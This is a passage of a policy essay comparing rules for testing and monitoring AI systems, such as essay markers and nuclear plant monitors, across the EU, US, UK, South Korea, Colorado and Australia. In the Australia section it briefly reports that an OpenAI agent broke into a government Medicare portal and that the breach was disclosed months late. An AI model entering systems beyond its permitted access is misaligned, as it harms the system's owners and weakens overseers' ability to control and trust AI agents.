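Nuclear regulators are also working together on AI. The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is running an international sandbox called RegLab from March 2025 to September 2027 (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025, *International Regulatory Sandbox*). RegLab's supporters include regulators or technical bodies from Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Britain and the United States.

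NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* summarises the project's first cycle, which developed a hypothetical case of AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data. The participants thought the system could detect problems earlier and perhaps reduce costs. They also concluded that where safety depended heavily on an AI system, its ability to explain its output would not be enough, and the plant would still need several layers of protection. An explanation might help an operator understand an alarm, but it can't help if the AI misses a fault and raises no alarm.

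The participants also wanted better evidence that the data represented the plant. They recommended working groups on standards for verifying and validating AI, and on the practical limits of its use. It seems that even the regulators with the most experience of approving software have not yet agreed how to test AI.

### How far AI has entered safety functions

In April 2024, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) said that Britain's civil nuclear sector had not used AI to perform any critical safety or security function. Two years later, ONR found only limited examples of AI in nuclear operations in Britain or abroad, particularly in support of safety-related functions.

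Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), another study for ONR, proposes introducing AI gradually. Operators would start with uses that have little direct effect on safety, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance. AI could then take on safety-related work where conventional equipment limits what the AI can do, which might include tripping a reactor if a conventional system or a person provides a backup. Systems that are harder to monitor would come later, and only where the plant could tolerate a failure. Safety-critical uses would come last, and Adelard thinks some may never be feasible.

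The plan has three overlapping phases, and the longest would last up to ten years. The first phase is mostly research, and in March 2026 Adelard judged that the industry was still early in it. The first systems with AI would be accepted in the second phase, in roles that need only low reliability.

Nuclear regulators have a long record of approving conventional software, but almost none of approving AI for safety functions. Supporters of sector regulation can reasonably say that a safety regulator's job is to keep a technology out until someone can justify it. But refusing every system would block useful ones along with dangerous ones. The sandbox report cites an estimate that automated waste sorting could save more than £400 million and keep workers away from hazards.

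### Exam regulators have weaker powers

Exam regulators have some of the same advantages as nuclear regulators. They know what marks are used for, how much a point matters near a grade boundary and how students can appeal. But they have less power to block particular software.

In England, Ofqual decides which organisations may award regulated qualifications and sets the conditions they must meet. It can fine an exam board that breaks those conditions or withdraw the board's recognition. Ofqual bars marking by AI alone, but its formal approval covers exam boards and qualifications, not each marking tool. An exam board doesn't have to wait for consent to use a marking tool, as Nuclear Electric did for its protection software. Withdrawing recognition would be a drastic response to one faulty tool, because it could disrupt exams for students who had nothing to do with the problem.

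New Zealand has even less separation between the examiner and the regulator. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) oversees the country's school qualifications and also runs its own marking software. It commissioned outside reviews and published their findings, which is more than many developers do. But NZQA itself decided to let the software set marks, and no separate exam regulator had to agree.

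New Jersey is a customer of the company that scores its essays, so it can write accuracy requirements into the contract and refuse to renew it if the results are poor. This gives the state influence, but having promised schools quick and cheap results, it may be reluctant to look for problems that would delay them.

Weaker powers may be reasonable for exam regulators, since a wrong mark is usually easier to correct than a reactor accident. They could still adopt the written safety case without the rest of nuclear regulation. An exam board would have to argue, with evidence, that the software is accurate near the pass mark, that human markers catch the scripts it can't handle, and that appeals correct the remaining errors in time. The regulator could then reject the weakest part of the argument before any student received a mark. Unlike a test of the software alone, the safety case would also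 cover the board's staff and procedures.

### Gaps and differences between sectors

Critics of sector regulation object that many high-risk uses of AI have no equivalent of a nuclear regulator. Companies in many industries use software to screen job applicants, for example. If governments relied on sector regulators alone, the amount of testing would depend on which regulators already existed, and applicants rejected by faulty software might have little protection.

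Standards of evidence also differ between sectors. Littlewood and colleagues found that a safety case from one industry might not be acceptable in another, even within Britain, and said the reasons needed investigation. A company that sold the same anomaly detector to railways and power stations might have to justify it twice, in different ways. It could face the same problem within one sector if it sold to several countries.

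Some regulators may also lack the money or expertise to judge AI. Even ONR depended on competitive government grants for its sandbox projects, and it acknowledged that this could prevent future projects when the industry needed them. The second project also aimed to accelerate the use of AI, and ONR has a duty to help the organisations it regulates to grow. This may encourage useful innovation, but it could also put pressure on a regulator whose main strength is its willingness to refuse applications. Having real applications assessed by a team separate from the sandbox team reduces this risk, though both teams work for ONR.

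Supporters reply that some differences between sectors are justified. A reactor needs protection against events that may never happen, while an exam board can check its software against thousands of human marks each year, so the same test would not suit both. Sectors can also share methods without sharing a regulator. IEC 61513 adapted a general safety standard to nuclear plants, and for its second sandbox ONR drew on a car-industry method for assuring machine learning.

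This answers the complaint about differences well, but it doesn't fill the gaps. Hiring software would still need a general law or a new regulator. Governments could combine the two approaches by applying a general testing duty wherever no sector regulator can stop an unsafe system before use. They would have to check each regulator's actual powers, because software can come into use without the consent of a knowledgeable regulator, as exam marking shows.

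## The case for testing in each place of use and after each major change

An exam board could get inaccurate marks from essay-marking software that its provider had tested thoroughly, because the provider tested it on different students writing different essays. Supporters of local testing conclude that those who deploy the software should test it where they will use it before relying on it, and again when the software or the setting changes.

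Where scoring software is used affects more than the accuracy of its scores. Suppose a country buys software like New Zealand's and hires enough examiners to mark 10% of scripts, the share the software flagged for human marking in the provider's tests. If the country's students write about topics unlike those in the tests and the software flags 30%, the examiners will have three times the expected work and the same deadline. The scoring model may be as accurate as the provider promised, but students will still get late or hurried marks.

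Nuclear engineers already retest protection equipment after installing it in the plant. Local tests would matter even more for AI that looks for anomalies in plant data, because it learns what is normal from the plants in its training data, and a vibration that is normal in one pump could be a sign of a fault in another.

The obvious objection is that testing in every school district is wasteful, because the provider could test its software once on behalf of all of them. Supporters can answer that each district's test would add information about how the software performs with its own students, staff and procedures. This answer is convincing where settings really differ, and software has sometimes done much worse in a new setting than in its original tests. It is less convincing for two neighbouring districts that set the same exam.

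### The duty on US federal agencies

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) makes the agency that uses a system responsible for testing it, rather than the company that made it. It is therefore closer to the local-testing view than the EU's AI Act is.

Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, it must test the AI in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes" and identify the benefits it expects. Suppose the Defense Department's schools wanted software to mark a final exam and decided that this use was high-impact. The department would probably need evidence of how many of its own students the software would wrongly pass or fail, not just evidence that it agreed with human markers on the vendor's essays. But OMB sets no metrics, sample sizes or pass marks for these tests, so the department would decide what counted as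 good evidence.

Agencies often can't see the code, model or training data of the AI they buy, so OMB suggests two other ways to test it. The agency can send inputs to the service and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. The first seems more trustworthy because the agency sees every answer itself. A vendor that receives the test data could train its system on them, and the system may then look accurate in tests but do badly in use. OMB encourages agencies to check for this. An agency testing an AI essay marker could reduce the risk by sending the essays without the human marks and comparing those marks with the system's itself.

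The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the AI's purpose, its costs and benefits compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system reviews the assessment for gaps. An official then reads the reviewer's comments and signs to accept the risk. The reviewer doesn't have to repeat any tests, and may work for the same managers as the project team.

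Agencies can run pilots without meeting these requirements in full. A pilot must be small and temporary, and the agency's chief AI officer must certify it. People must be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable. The exemption is reasonable because an agency can hardly learn how a system works in its own setting without trying it there. But OMB sets no numerical limit on a pilot's size or length, and it doesn't prohibit using the results in real decisions. With the officer's approval, a school system could mark a few hundred real exams with software it had barely tested.

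The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system. The officer must first find, in a written risk assessment, that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and must certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must publish a summary of its reasons.

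Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they met the requirements. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. A student with a wrong mark couldn't enforce these requirements, though, because the memo creates no rights for the public.

OMB's emphasis on speed also works against local testing. Agencies must reuse existing assessments of AI performance, and should streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. This saves money when two offices use the same system in the same way, but it gives a busy agency an excuse to rely on a test done in a very different setting.

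### How agencies prepared for the deadline

Agencies published most of their compliance plans in September and October 2025. In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) compared four of these plans and found large differences. The Department of Homeland Security had its own framework for identifying high-risk systems, and the General Services Administration had a safety team to review them. Neither had disclosed whether it had granted any waivers. The Department of Labor expected to grant none and had created a form for impact assessments. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a much smaller body, also expected no waivers but was still working out its policy and procedures.

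Langevin wrote in March 2026, so this comparison shows how agencies were preparing, not whether they complied. A 2023 study that Langevin cites gave reason to doubt that they would. It could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under earlier federal AI rules, and it found that nearly half of agencies had not published the required inventory of their AI uses. The inventories and waiver summaries that agencies must now publish are the natural place to check compliance with M-25-21, but even a complete inventory would reveal little about the quality of the tests.

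### Trials on real cases in the EU

The AI Act doesn't require deployers to repeat the provider's tests. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and make sure that any input data they control suit its purpose. The Act does let providers try a system in a realistic setting before release, either alone or with an organisation that plans to use it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* reproduces the main rule, which comes with several conditions:

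- The provider submits a test plan to the market surveillance authority and registers the trial. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the provider may treat this as approval, unless national law requires an explicit decision.
- The people affected give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The Act makes a limited exception for law enforcement.
- The trial lasts no more than six months, and the provider can extend it by up to six more.
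- Qualified people oversee the trial, and those who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability get appropriate protection.
- Staff can reverse or disregard whatever the system produces.

An exam board could easily meet the last condition by letting the software mark live scripts in the background while only the human marks count. The consent condition is harder to meet. Under the rule in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, students must agree freely after receiving clear information about the trial, but some may feel unable to refuse the organisation that marks their exam. Refusals could also distort the results. If second-language writers make up 10% of candidates, and 40% of them agree to take part compared with 80% of the others, they would supply only about 5% of the test scripts.

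Testing the software on last year's scripts might avoid the problem, because their marks are already final and the test probably wouldn't count as a real-world trial. Data-protection law would still apply. The board would learn how well the software marks its essays, but not whether its staff can handle the flagged scripts in time.

The Act generally exempts research and testing before release, but expressly excludes real-world testing from the exemption. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) notes that providers also can't avoid the rules by calling a product a "beta", because even supplying it free of charge can count as putting it on the market.

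The European Union widened these rules in the Digital Omnibus of July 2026. Article 60 used to cover only the uses listed in Annex III, but now also covers products such as medical devices and lifts. A new Article 60a lets member states allow trials of AI in aircraft, road vehicles, machinery and other products that have their own approval laws. A state that wants such trials must first adopt a framework for them and notify the European Commission. The provider and the authority must agree on a test plan, so the authority's silence apparently does not count as approval.

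Most of the safeguards in Article 60, including consent and the time limit, also apply under Article 60a. The condition that staff can reverse the system's outputs was left out, probably deliberately, because a car's braking can't be undone. The nuclear regulator is still responsible for trials of AI in a reactor's protection system.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A provider that wants more guidance can apply to a regulatory sandbox, where it develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with an authority. The plan can include a real-world trial. Every EU country must have its own or a shared sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the EU first intended.

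In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) mainly doubts whether providers will want to take part in sandboxes. Britain's financial regulator opened the first sandbox for financial technology in 2016, and some of its successors relaxed the rules for participants. AI sandboxes can't do this, and a provider that completes one gets no presumption that its system complies with the Act. Ahern thinks that harmonised standards may therefore look like a better route. Most of those standards are still missing, however, so a sandbox may be more attractive now than it seemed in 2025. Authorities also can't fine providers under the Act for following the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

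Ahern also warns that sandboxes use a lot of staff time to help a few companies, and that different countries might interpret the Act differently. A provider could then choose the country with the most lenient interpretation. A more basic limitation for local testing is that sandboxes serve providers before release, so an exam board that buys the finished product two years later gets no test of its own.

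### Rules on change

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system after release. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

The exception for planned changes could help, for example, an essay-marking company that plans to retrain its software every summer on that year's scripts. The company can describe in its technical file the retraining and how it will keep the system compliant. It then needs no new assessment each year, provided the results stay within that description.

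It is less clear how much an unplanned change has to affect compliance before a new assessment is needed. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) quotes both the Act's definition and recital 128, which differ slightly. Under the definition, compliance "is affected", whereas the recital calls for a new assessment if a change, such as a new operating system, "may affect" compliance. The recital's version makes more sense because a provider often can't tell whether a change has affected compliance until it has tested the system again. However, recitals only help to interpret the law.

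The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also allows planned changes to medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes and their risks, how the manufacturer will test each change, and what results the change must achieve. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

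The FDA, however, reads the plan first. An essay-marking company in the EU assesses its own system, so no outsider has to approve its list of planned changes. The company could be tempted to write an entry as broad as "replacing the language model with a newer version". An authority could later decide that this was too vague, but by then students might have received marks from the new model.

M-25-21 defines a "significant modification" as an update to the AI, or to the context in which an agency uses it, that meaningfully changes its impact and makes earlier evaluations misleading. It doesn't matter whether anyone planned the change. This definition fits the purpose of retesting better than the EU's because it depends on whether the old evidence still describes the system. It also explicitly covers unchanged software in a changed setting.

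The duty attached to this definition is weaker than it sounds because each agency, as part of its impact assessment, writes its own procedures for reassessing a system after a significant modification. The passage that requires these procedures also mentions only modifications to the "underlying AI system", so an agency could argue that a change of context alone doesn't trigger them. The agency would still have to monitor for such changes.

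### When is it still the same system?

All these rules depend on people being able to tell when a system has become a different one. Ferrario illustrates the difficulty with software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease hits older patients hardest, and the provider responds by retraining the software overnight for a month. The provider also adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups and a new kind of explanation for each decision. The hospital's engineers make changes of their own. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists it is the same system, but doctors find the explanations useless and some stop trusting the software.

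Each change may have been too small to count as a substantial modification, even if together they produced a very different system. The Act defines a modification as "a change", and the definition doesn't cover how to treat a hundred small ones.

In Ferrario's other case, a vendor offers two border-control systems to two airports. The systems use the same models and went through the same tests, but one is faster and costs much more. The authorities consider them the same system for their purposes, but the vendor disagrees. Ferrario argues that the Act has rules for when a system changes over time but no test for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same.

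A school district that wants to rely on a neighbour's test of an essay-marking system has to know whether both use the same system. Even identical software can give different results if one district sends every doubtful essay to an examiner and the other sends only the most doubtful. EU law on medical devices offers a partial model, as it lets a manufacturer use clinical data from another company's device if it shows that the two are technically, biologically and clinically equivalent. A similar rule for essay markers might require the same version and settings, and similar students and tasks.

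Ferrario proposes treating two systems as the same if they have the same function, must meet the same requirements, and meet them equally well at that moment. Taken literally, this means a system would count as new whenever its accuracy dipped. Ferrario therefore suggests combining accuracy, safety, fairness and other qualities into one score with a few broad bands, so that a system would need a new assessment only when it moved from one band to another.

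Score bands would spare providers from reassessing trivial changes, but a combined score can hide an important one. Suppose an update makes an essay-marking system more accurate overall but harsher on second-language writers. The two effects could cancel out and leave the system in the same band. Separate limits for each group would prevent this but would require more frequent reassessments.

### Systems already on the market

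The EU's exemption for existing systems also depends on whether a change is significant. The Omnibus explains that the exemption covers a whole "type and model". If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the high-risk duties start, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without a conformity assessment, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company that sold its essay marker to one private school in November 2027 could sell the same version to hundreds more schools in 2028. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

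Supporters of local testing would object to this exemption, because each new school is a new setting and therefore a reason to test. The exemption is easier to apply to lifts, which have model numbers and leave the factory one at a time, than to an online service that its provider updates every week.

It is also unclear whether a new purpose ends the exemption. The amended article mentions only changes in design, but an older recital, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, refers to changes in "design or intended purpose" and treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

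### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer sometimes has to take over the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. Under Article 25, which appears in its amended form in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens if the deployer does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
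- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk

An exam board that sold a company's software to schools under its own brand would therefore become the provider, although its contract with the company could divide the duties differently.

The original provider is then no longer responsible for that system, but it has to help. Since the Omnibus, the AI Act Service Desk text has listed technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and access for testing as part of that help. Authorities can fine a provider that refuses. Trade secrets remain protected, so a board might not get everything it wants.

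The original provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to the maker of a general chatbot, which can't prepare for every use customers might invent. But a school that used the chatbot to mark final exams anyway would have to assess a system it knew little about, with no right to the documents it needed.

### One essay marker, two exams

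Suppose a public exam board in an EU country uses a company's software to mark essays in a language exam. The company completed a conformity assessment in 2028. In 2029 the board starts using the software for its history exam as well, and the company replaces the underlying language model. Either change could affect the marks. History essays earn credit for evidence and argument, which the software may not have been trained to assess, and the new model may give lower marks than the old one for the same work.

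| Rule | Who must retest for the history exam? | Who must retest after the model update? |
|---|---|---|
| **EU, if the stated purpose covers history** | Nobody | The company, if the change is a substantial modification |
| **EU, if it does not** | Probably the board, with the company's help | The company for the language exam, and probably the board for history |
| **EU, if the company first sold the software before December 2027** | Possibly nobody until 2030 | The company, if the change to the design is significant |
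| **M-25-21, if the board were a federal agency and the use high-impact** | The agency | The agency, if its old tests are now misleading |
| **The FDA's approach, if it applied to exams** | The company, which would probably need new approval | The company, under its approved plan if the plan covers the update |

The hardest case is one where the system's stated purpose doesn't cover history. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change to the system, so the board could argue that it has made none because the software is the same. But the intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use, and under recital 128 a system with a new purpose should count as a new system, so an authority would probably expect a new assessment. Even if the board won the argument, it would still be at fault for ignoring the provider's instructions. The separate rule on new purposes wouldn't apply,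 because it covers only systems that were not high-risk before.

The company could avoid all this by stating from the start that its software is for marking essays in any secondary-school exam. It would then need evidence about history essays before release, but the board would have no legal duty to check the software on its own history exam. Supporters of local testing would see this as the main weakness of the EU's approach.

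If a third firm supplies the language model, the essay-marking company must still ensure that its own system complies. Article 25 requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the company needs. The company would benefit from asking for advance notice of updates, because its software could otherwise change without its knowledge.

Whatever the law requires, the board would be wise to test the two changes separately. It could take 300 old scripts from each exam, have examiners mark them without seeing the software's scores, and run both the old and the new model on all 600. If the new model did worse than the old one on both exams, the update would be the likely cause. If both models did well on the language exam and badly on history, the new use would be the problem. A board that tested only the new model on history essays couldn't tell which change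 had caused a poor result.

### Deployers without the data or the skill

The main objection to local testing is that many deployers can't do it well. A large exam board has thousands of marked scripts and staff who understand statistics, but a small college may have neither. Langevin expects the same problem in the US government, where testing depends on people who understand both AI and the agency's work. Small agencies may struggle to find such people, and some of these agencies make decisions about people who are already disadvantaged.

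Sample-size calculations support part of this objection. Suppose a college re-marks 100 scripts by hand and decides to investigate the software if six or more of its pass-or-fail decisions were wrong. If the provider found an error rate of 2% but the true rate at the college is 10%, the college has about a 94% chance of noticing. If the true rate is 4%, twice what the provider found, the chance is only about 21%. Results for small groups would be even less informative. If 20 of the scripts came from second-language writers and the software got none of them wrong, its error rate for such students could still be as high as 14%.

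A small local test can catch a serious failure, such as a wrong setting or a kind of essay that the software can't handle, but not a modest bias. Supporters can reply that this is enough if the provider has already done a larger test, because the college then only needs to check that nothing has gone badly wrong in its own use of the software. Colleges that set the same exam could also pool their scripts and share a statistician. With 2,000 scripts instead of 100, they would be very likely to notice an error rate of 4%.

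Pooling works less well for an unusual deployer, such as the only college that teaches in a minority language. It would have few scripts and no similar college to share them with, and the provider's tests would probably include few students like its own. It could have examiners mark every script alongside the software for the first year or two, which would protect its students and gradually build a test set. That would cost more than marking by hand alone, and a college that bought the software to save money might reasonably decide not to use it.

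## The case for light duties before release and checks afterwards

Supporters of light duties argue that if testing can cost so much that a small college gives up on useful software, a legal duty to test will keep many useful systems off the market, and small providers will struggle most to pay. Delay can also hurt people. New Zealand's students would have waited longer for their 2025 writing results if NZQA had first needed a year for an assessment. A test also covers only one version of a system, which the provider may replace a few months later. Supporters therefore want the law to encourage testing before release but rely mainly on monitoring, incident reports and liability.

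In *Korea's New AI Law*, Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano defend South Korea's version of this approach. They call the EU's conformity assessment a licensing regime in practice, and compare Korea's oversight to the enforcement of competition law. "Licensing" is too strong a word for the rules on exam software, because its provider will assess itself and need nobody's permission. The comparison with competition law is more useful. Competition authorities mostly investigate companies afterwards instead of approving their prices in advance. This works because rivals and customers notice bad behaviour and complain, and because the fines are large. Light duties for AI would need similar scrutiny and penalties.

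### What compliance would cost

In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated the AI Act's costs for an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000. Meeting the requirements would cost the provider €6,000 to €7,000, and verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the price. Users would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

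The Commission's consultants, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated a higher cost of about €29,000, or 17% of the price. Their figure included human oversight and assumed that the provider was not already doing any of the required work. They also estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up and about €71,000 a year maintaining it.

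Critics used these numbers to produce much larger totals. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, warned in 2021 that a small company with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. That is roughly the top estimate for a quality management system plus a year's maintenance. The think tank also predicted a €31 billion cost to the European economy over five years. CEPS researchers replied that this total applied the 17% to all AI spending, although the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

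The estimates differ mainly in how much work they assume a company already does and how many systems they count. All are forecasts made before the final Act, and nobody can check them against real spending until the duties start.

The number of customers matters as much as either assumption. Suppose an essay-marking company spends €250,000 on a new quality management system and €71,000 a year to maintain it. Over five years the total is €605,000, or about €1,200 per customer if the company sells to 500 school districts and €121,000 if it sells to five. This is the best evidence that fixed duties favour large firms.

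Testing could also cost more than the Commission's averages. If two examiners each mark 3,000 scripts at €3 a script, the marking costs €18,000, and settling their disagreements would add to that. But a responsible company would do much of this testing anyway, and the expense is small compared with the harm of giving thousands of students wrong results.

### South Korea's duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers both exam marking and reactor safety, but asks for much less before release than the EU's law. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* sets out most of its duties by article:

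| Article | What it asks of a company offering high-impact AI | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Obtain inspection and certification in advance | The company must "endeavour" to do so |
| 31 | Tell users in advance that the product uses AI | Mandatory, with a fine |
| 33 | Review in advance whether the AI is high-impact | Mandatory |
| 34 | Manage risks, explain results where technically possible, protect users, provide human oversight and keep safety records | Mandatory |
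| 35 | Assess the impact on basic rights | The company must "endeavour" to do so |

(Lee-Makiyama and colleagues place the certification clause in Article 31, but in the final Act that article covers notices to users.)

A company that sells essay-marking software in Korea must have a plan for managing risks, but it may release the software without an outside test if it has made some effort to get one. The Act doesn't specify how much effort is enough or what accuracy level the software must reach, and it doesn't require the company to set thresholds before testing.

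The Act uses public purchasing as an incentive instead. Government agencies must give priority to high-impact products that have been through an impact assessment, and Lee-Makiyama and colleagues describe a similar preference for tested and certified systems. This could work well for exam software, since public bodies are the main customers for school tests. An education authority could refuse to consider uncertified products, which would make the incentive almost as strong as a legal duty. The incentive would have little effect on hiring software, which mostly goes to private employers.

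Enforcement is weaker. The science ministry can inspect a company's premises and records and order it to stop breaking the rules. The law firm Cooley notes that the ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety, which could seriously harm a company with only one product. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry can't immediately fine a company for having no risk management plan. It must first order the company to correct the problem, and can fine it if it disobeys.

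The Act also does little to make harm visible, even though it supposedly relies on checks after release. Its explicit duty to monitor and respond to safety incidents, in Article 32, applies to systems trained with very large amounts of computation. The decree sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, far more than a specialised essay marker or plant monitor would normally need. The high-impact duties in Article 34 don't include reporting incidents to the ministry. Because the Act covers businesses that offer AI products and services, a school that uses essay-marking software probably has no duty to watch for mistakes.

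### What has happened since January 2026

The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that officials might extend this grace period if industry conditions warranted it.

Even these duties worried small companies. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) cites a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, an industry group, in which 98% of 101 local AI startups did not feel ready to comply. Startup Alliance had an interest in the result, and feeling unready doesn't show that compliance is expensive. Much of the complaint was about vague wording. In July 2026 Lee still considered the definition of high-impact AI unclear, although the decree refers to how widely a system is used, how severe and frequent its risks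 are, and the nature of the application. A startup might find a precise testing duty easier to plan for than a light duty it can't interpret.

Civil society groups, by contrast, objected that the Act requires assessments and documents but does little to address whether the resulting systems are safe. Lee reports that the country's human rights commission expected loopholes. Lee recommends enforcing the Act in phases with larger fines instead of extending the grace period.

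It is too early to tell from Korea whether light duties work. No company has had to fear a fine, so the absence of penalties doesn't show how well companies have behaved. Errors that monitoring missed would also be hard to count, because nobody reported them.

### Colorado drops its impact assessments

Colorado passed a stricter law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The original law required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. It also required deployers to carry out annual impact assessments, which included the metrics they used to judge the system. The law would have made many companies look for problems before anyone complained, although it did not require systems to pass a test.

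Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* lists the main objections as the law's expense and the risk that technology companies might avoid doing business in the state. Lawmakers postponed the law to 30 June 2026 and then replaced it with SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law has neither the duty of care nor the annual assessments.

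The replacement covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, in fields such as education, employment, lending and healthcare. Developers must tell deployers about the tool's intended uses and known limitations. Deployers must notify people before using the tool, and must explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days. People can correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, unless it was deliberate or repeated.

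PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the change in Colorado's law as a move from regulating technology to regulating its results. That is a fair description for individual decisions. A student who failed because of a machine's mark might get an explanation and a human reader, if the mark counts as a decision about education. But the law no longer requires companies to look for errors across a whole group, and a student who asks for a review learns only about their own essay.

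Neither side is content with the result. The privacy group EPIC objects that many likely users of these tools are exempt and that people can't sue over violations of their new rights. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state's draft rules go beyond the law, and asks for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The Chamber also complains, reasonably, that the state has published no quantitative analysis of the costs. Without one, nobody can say how much businesses saved when Colorado weakened the law.

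The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave that date.

### Australia changes course twice

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. They would have applied to developers and deployers. *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (Abbott, 2024) lists testing, human control and a right to challenge automated decisions among them. Another guardrail was a conformity assessment, so the proposal came fairly close to the EU's approach.

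The government shelved the guardrails in December 2025, when it published its National AI Plan. *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (Johnson, 2025) describes this as giving business what it wanted. The plan instead relied on existing laws, which mostly apply whatever technology a company uses, and on existing sector regulators, who would be advised by a new AI Safety Institute. The government promised to add rules if this approach proved inadequate (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Keep Australians safe*).

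Less than a year later, in July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would legislate standards for AI, which AAP called a shift from the earlier light-touch approach. It then emerged that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government Medicare statistics portal on 18 June and that the company hadn't told the government until September.

On 10 November Albanese announced plans for a dedicated regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the new standards would require companies offering frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, to manage serious risks and report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the AI Safety Institute would check models independently and that companies that refused could face penalties. The government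 expects to introduce legislation on the standards in early 2027.

These plans don't revive the 2024 proposal, which covered high-risk uses. A small company's essay marker would probably fall outside the new standards unless it ran on a frontier model, and even then the checks would cover the model and not the marking. The Medicare case weakens the argument for relying on companies to report their own incidents. Its direct effects were minor, as Albanese acknowledged, but the government had no chance to respond for about three months.

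### Monitoring and incident reports in the EU

The EU requires checks after release as well as before. Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, and to write a plan for doing so. Deployers must monitor the system too and tell the provider about problems. A provider that finds its system no longer meets the requirements must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

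Checks after release can reveal faults that no earlier test could have found, such as a drop in accuracy after schools change how they teach essay writing. But the provider often doesn't have the data it needs. An essay-marking company sees the scripts and its own scores, but it sees successful appeals only if the exam board shares them. The Act leaves the details of that exchange largely to the two organisations.

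Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident is serious if it causes death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights. Providers normally have 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

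Wrong exam marks fit this definition badly. The Massachusetts scoring fault harmed nobody's health and damaged no property. If the same fault occurred in an EU country and affected students at random, the company could argue that it breached no fundamental right either, and that there was nothing to report. The same number of wrong scores concentrated among disabled students would probably meet the definition, but the company would have to discover the pattern first.

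People affected by a system can also complain to a market surveillance authority, and some can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in a decision. These rights help a student who already suspects an error.

### What people can sue for

Liability should make companies careful without requiring specific tests. A provider that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to find faults, and can decide which tests are worth the money. This is a good answer to the problem of cost if victims can win their cases.

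The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes some cases easier for victims. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused their damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises from a later software update under its control, which partly deals with the objection that tests go out of date.

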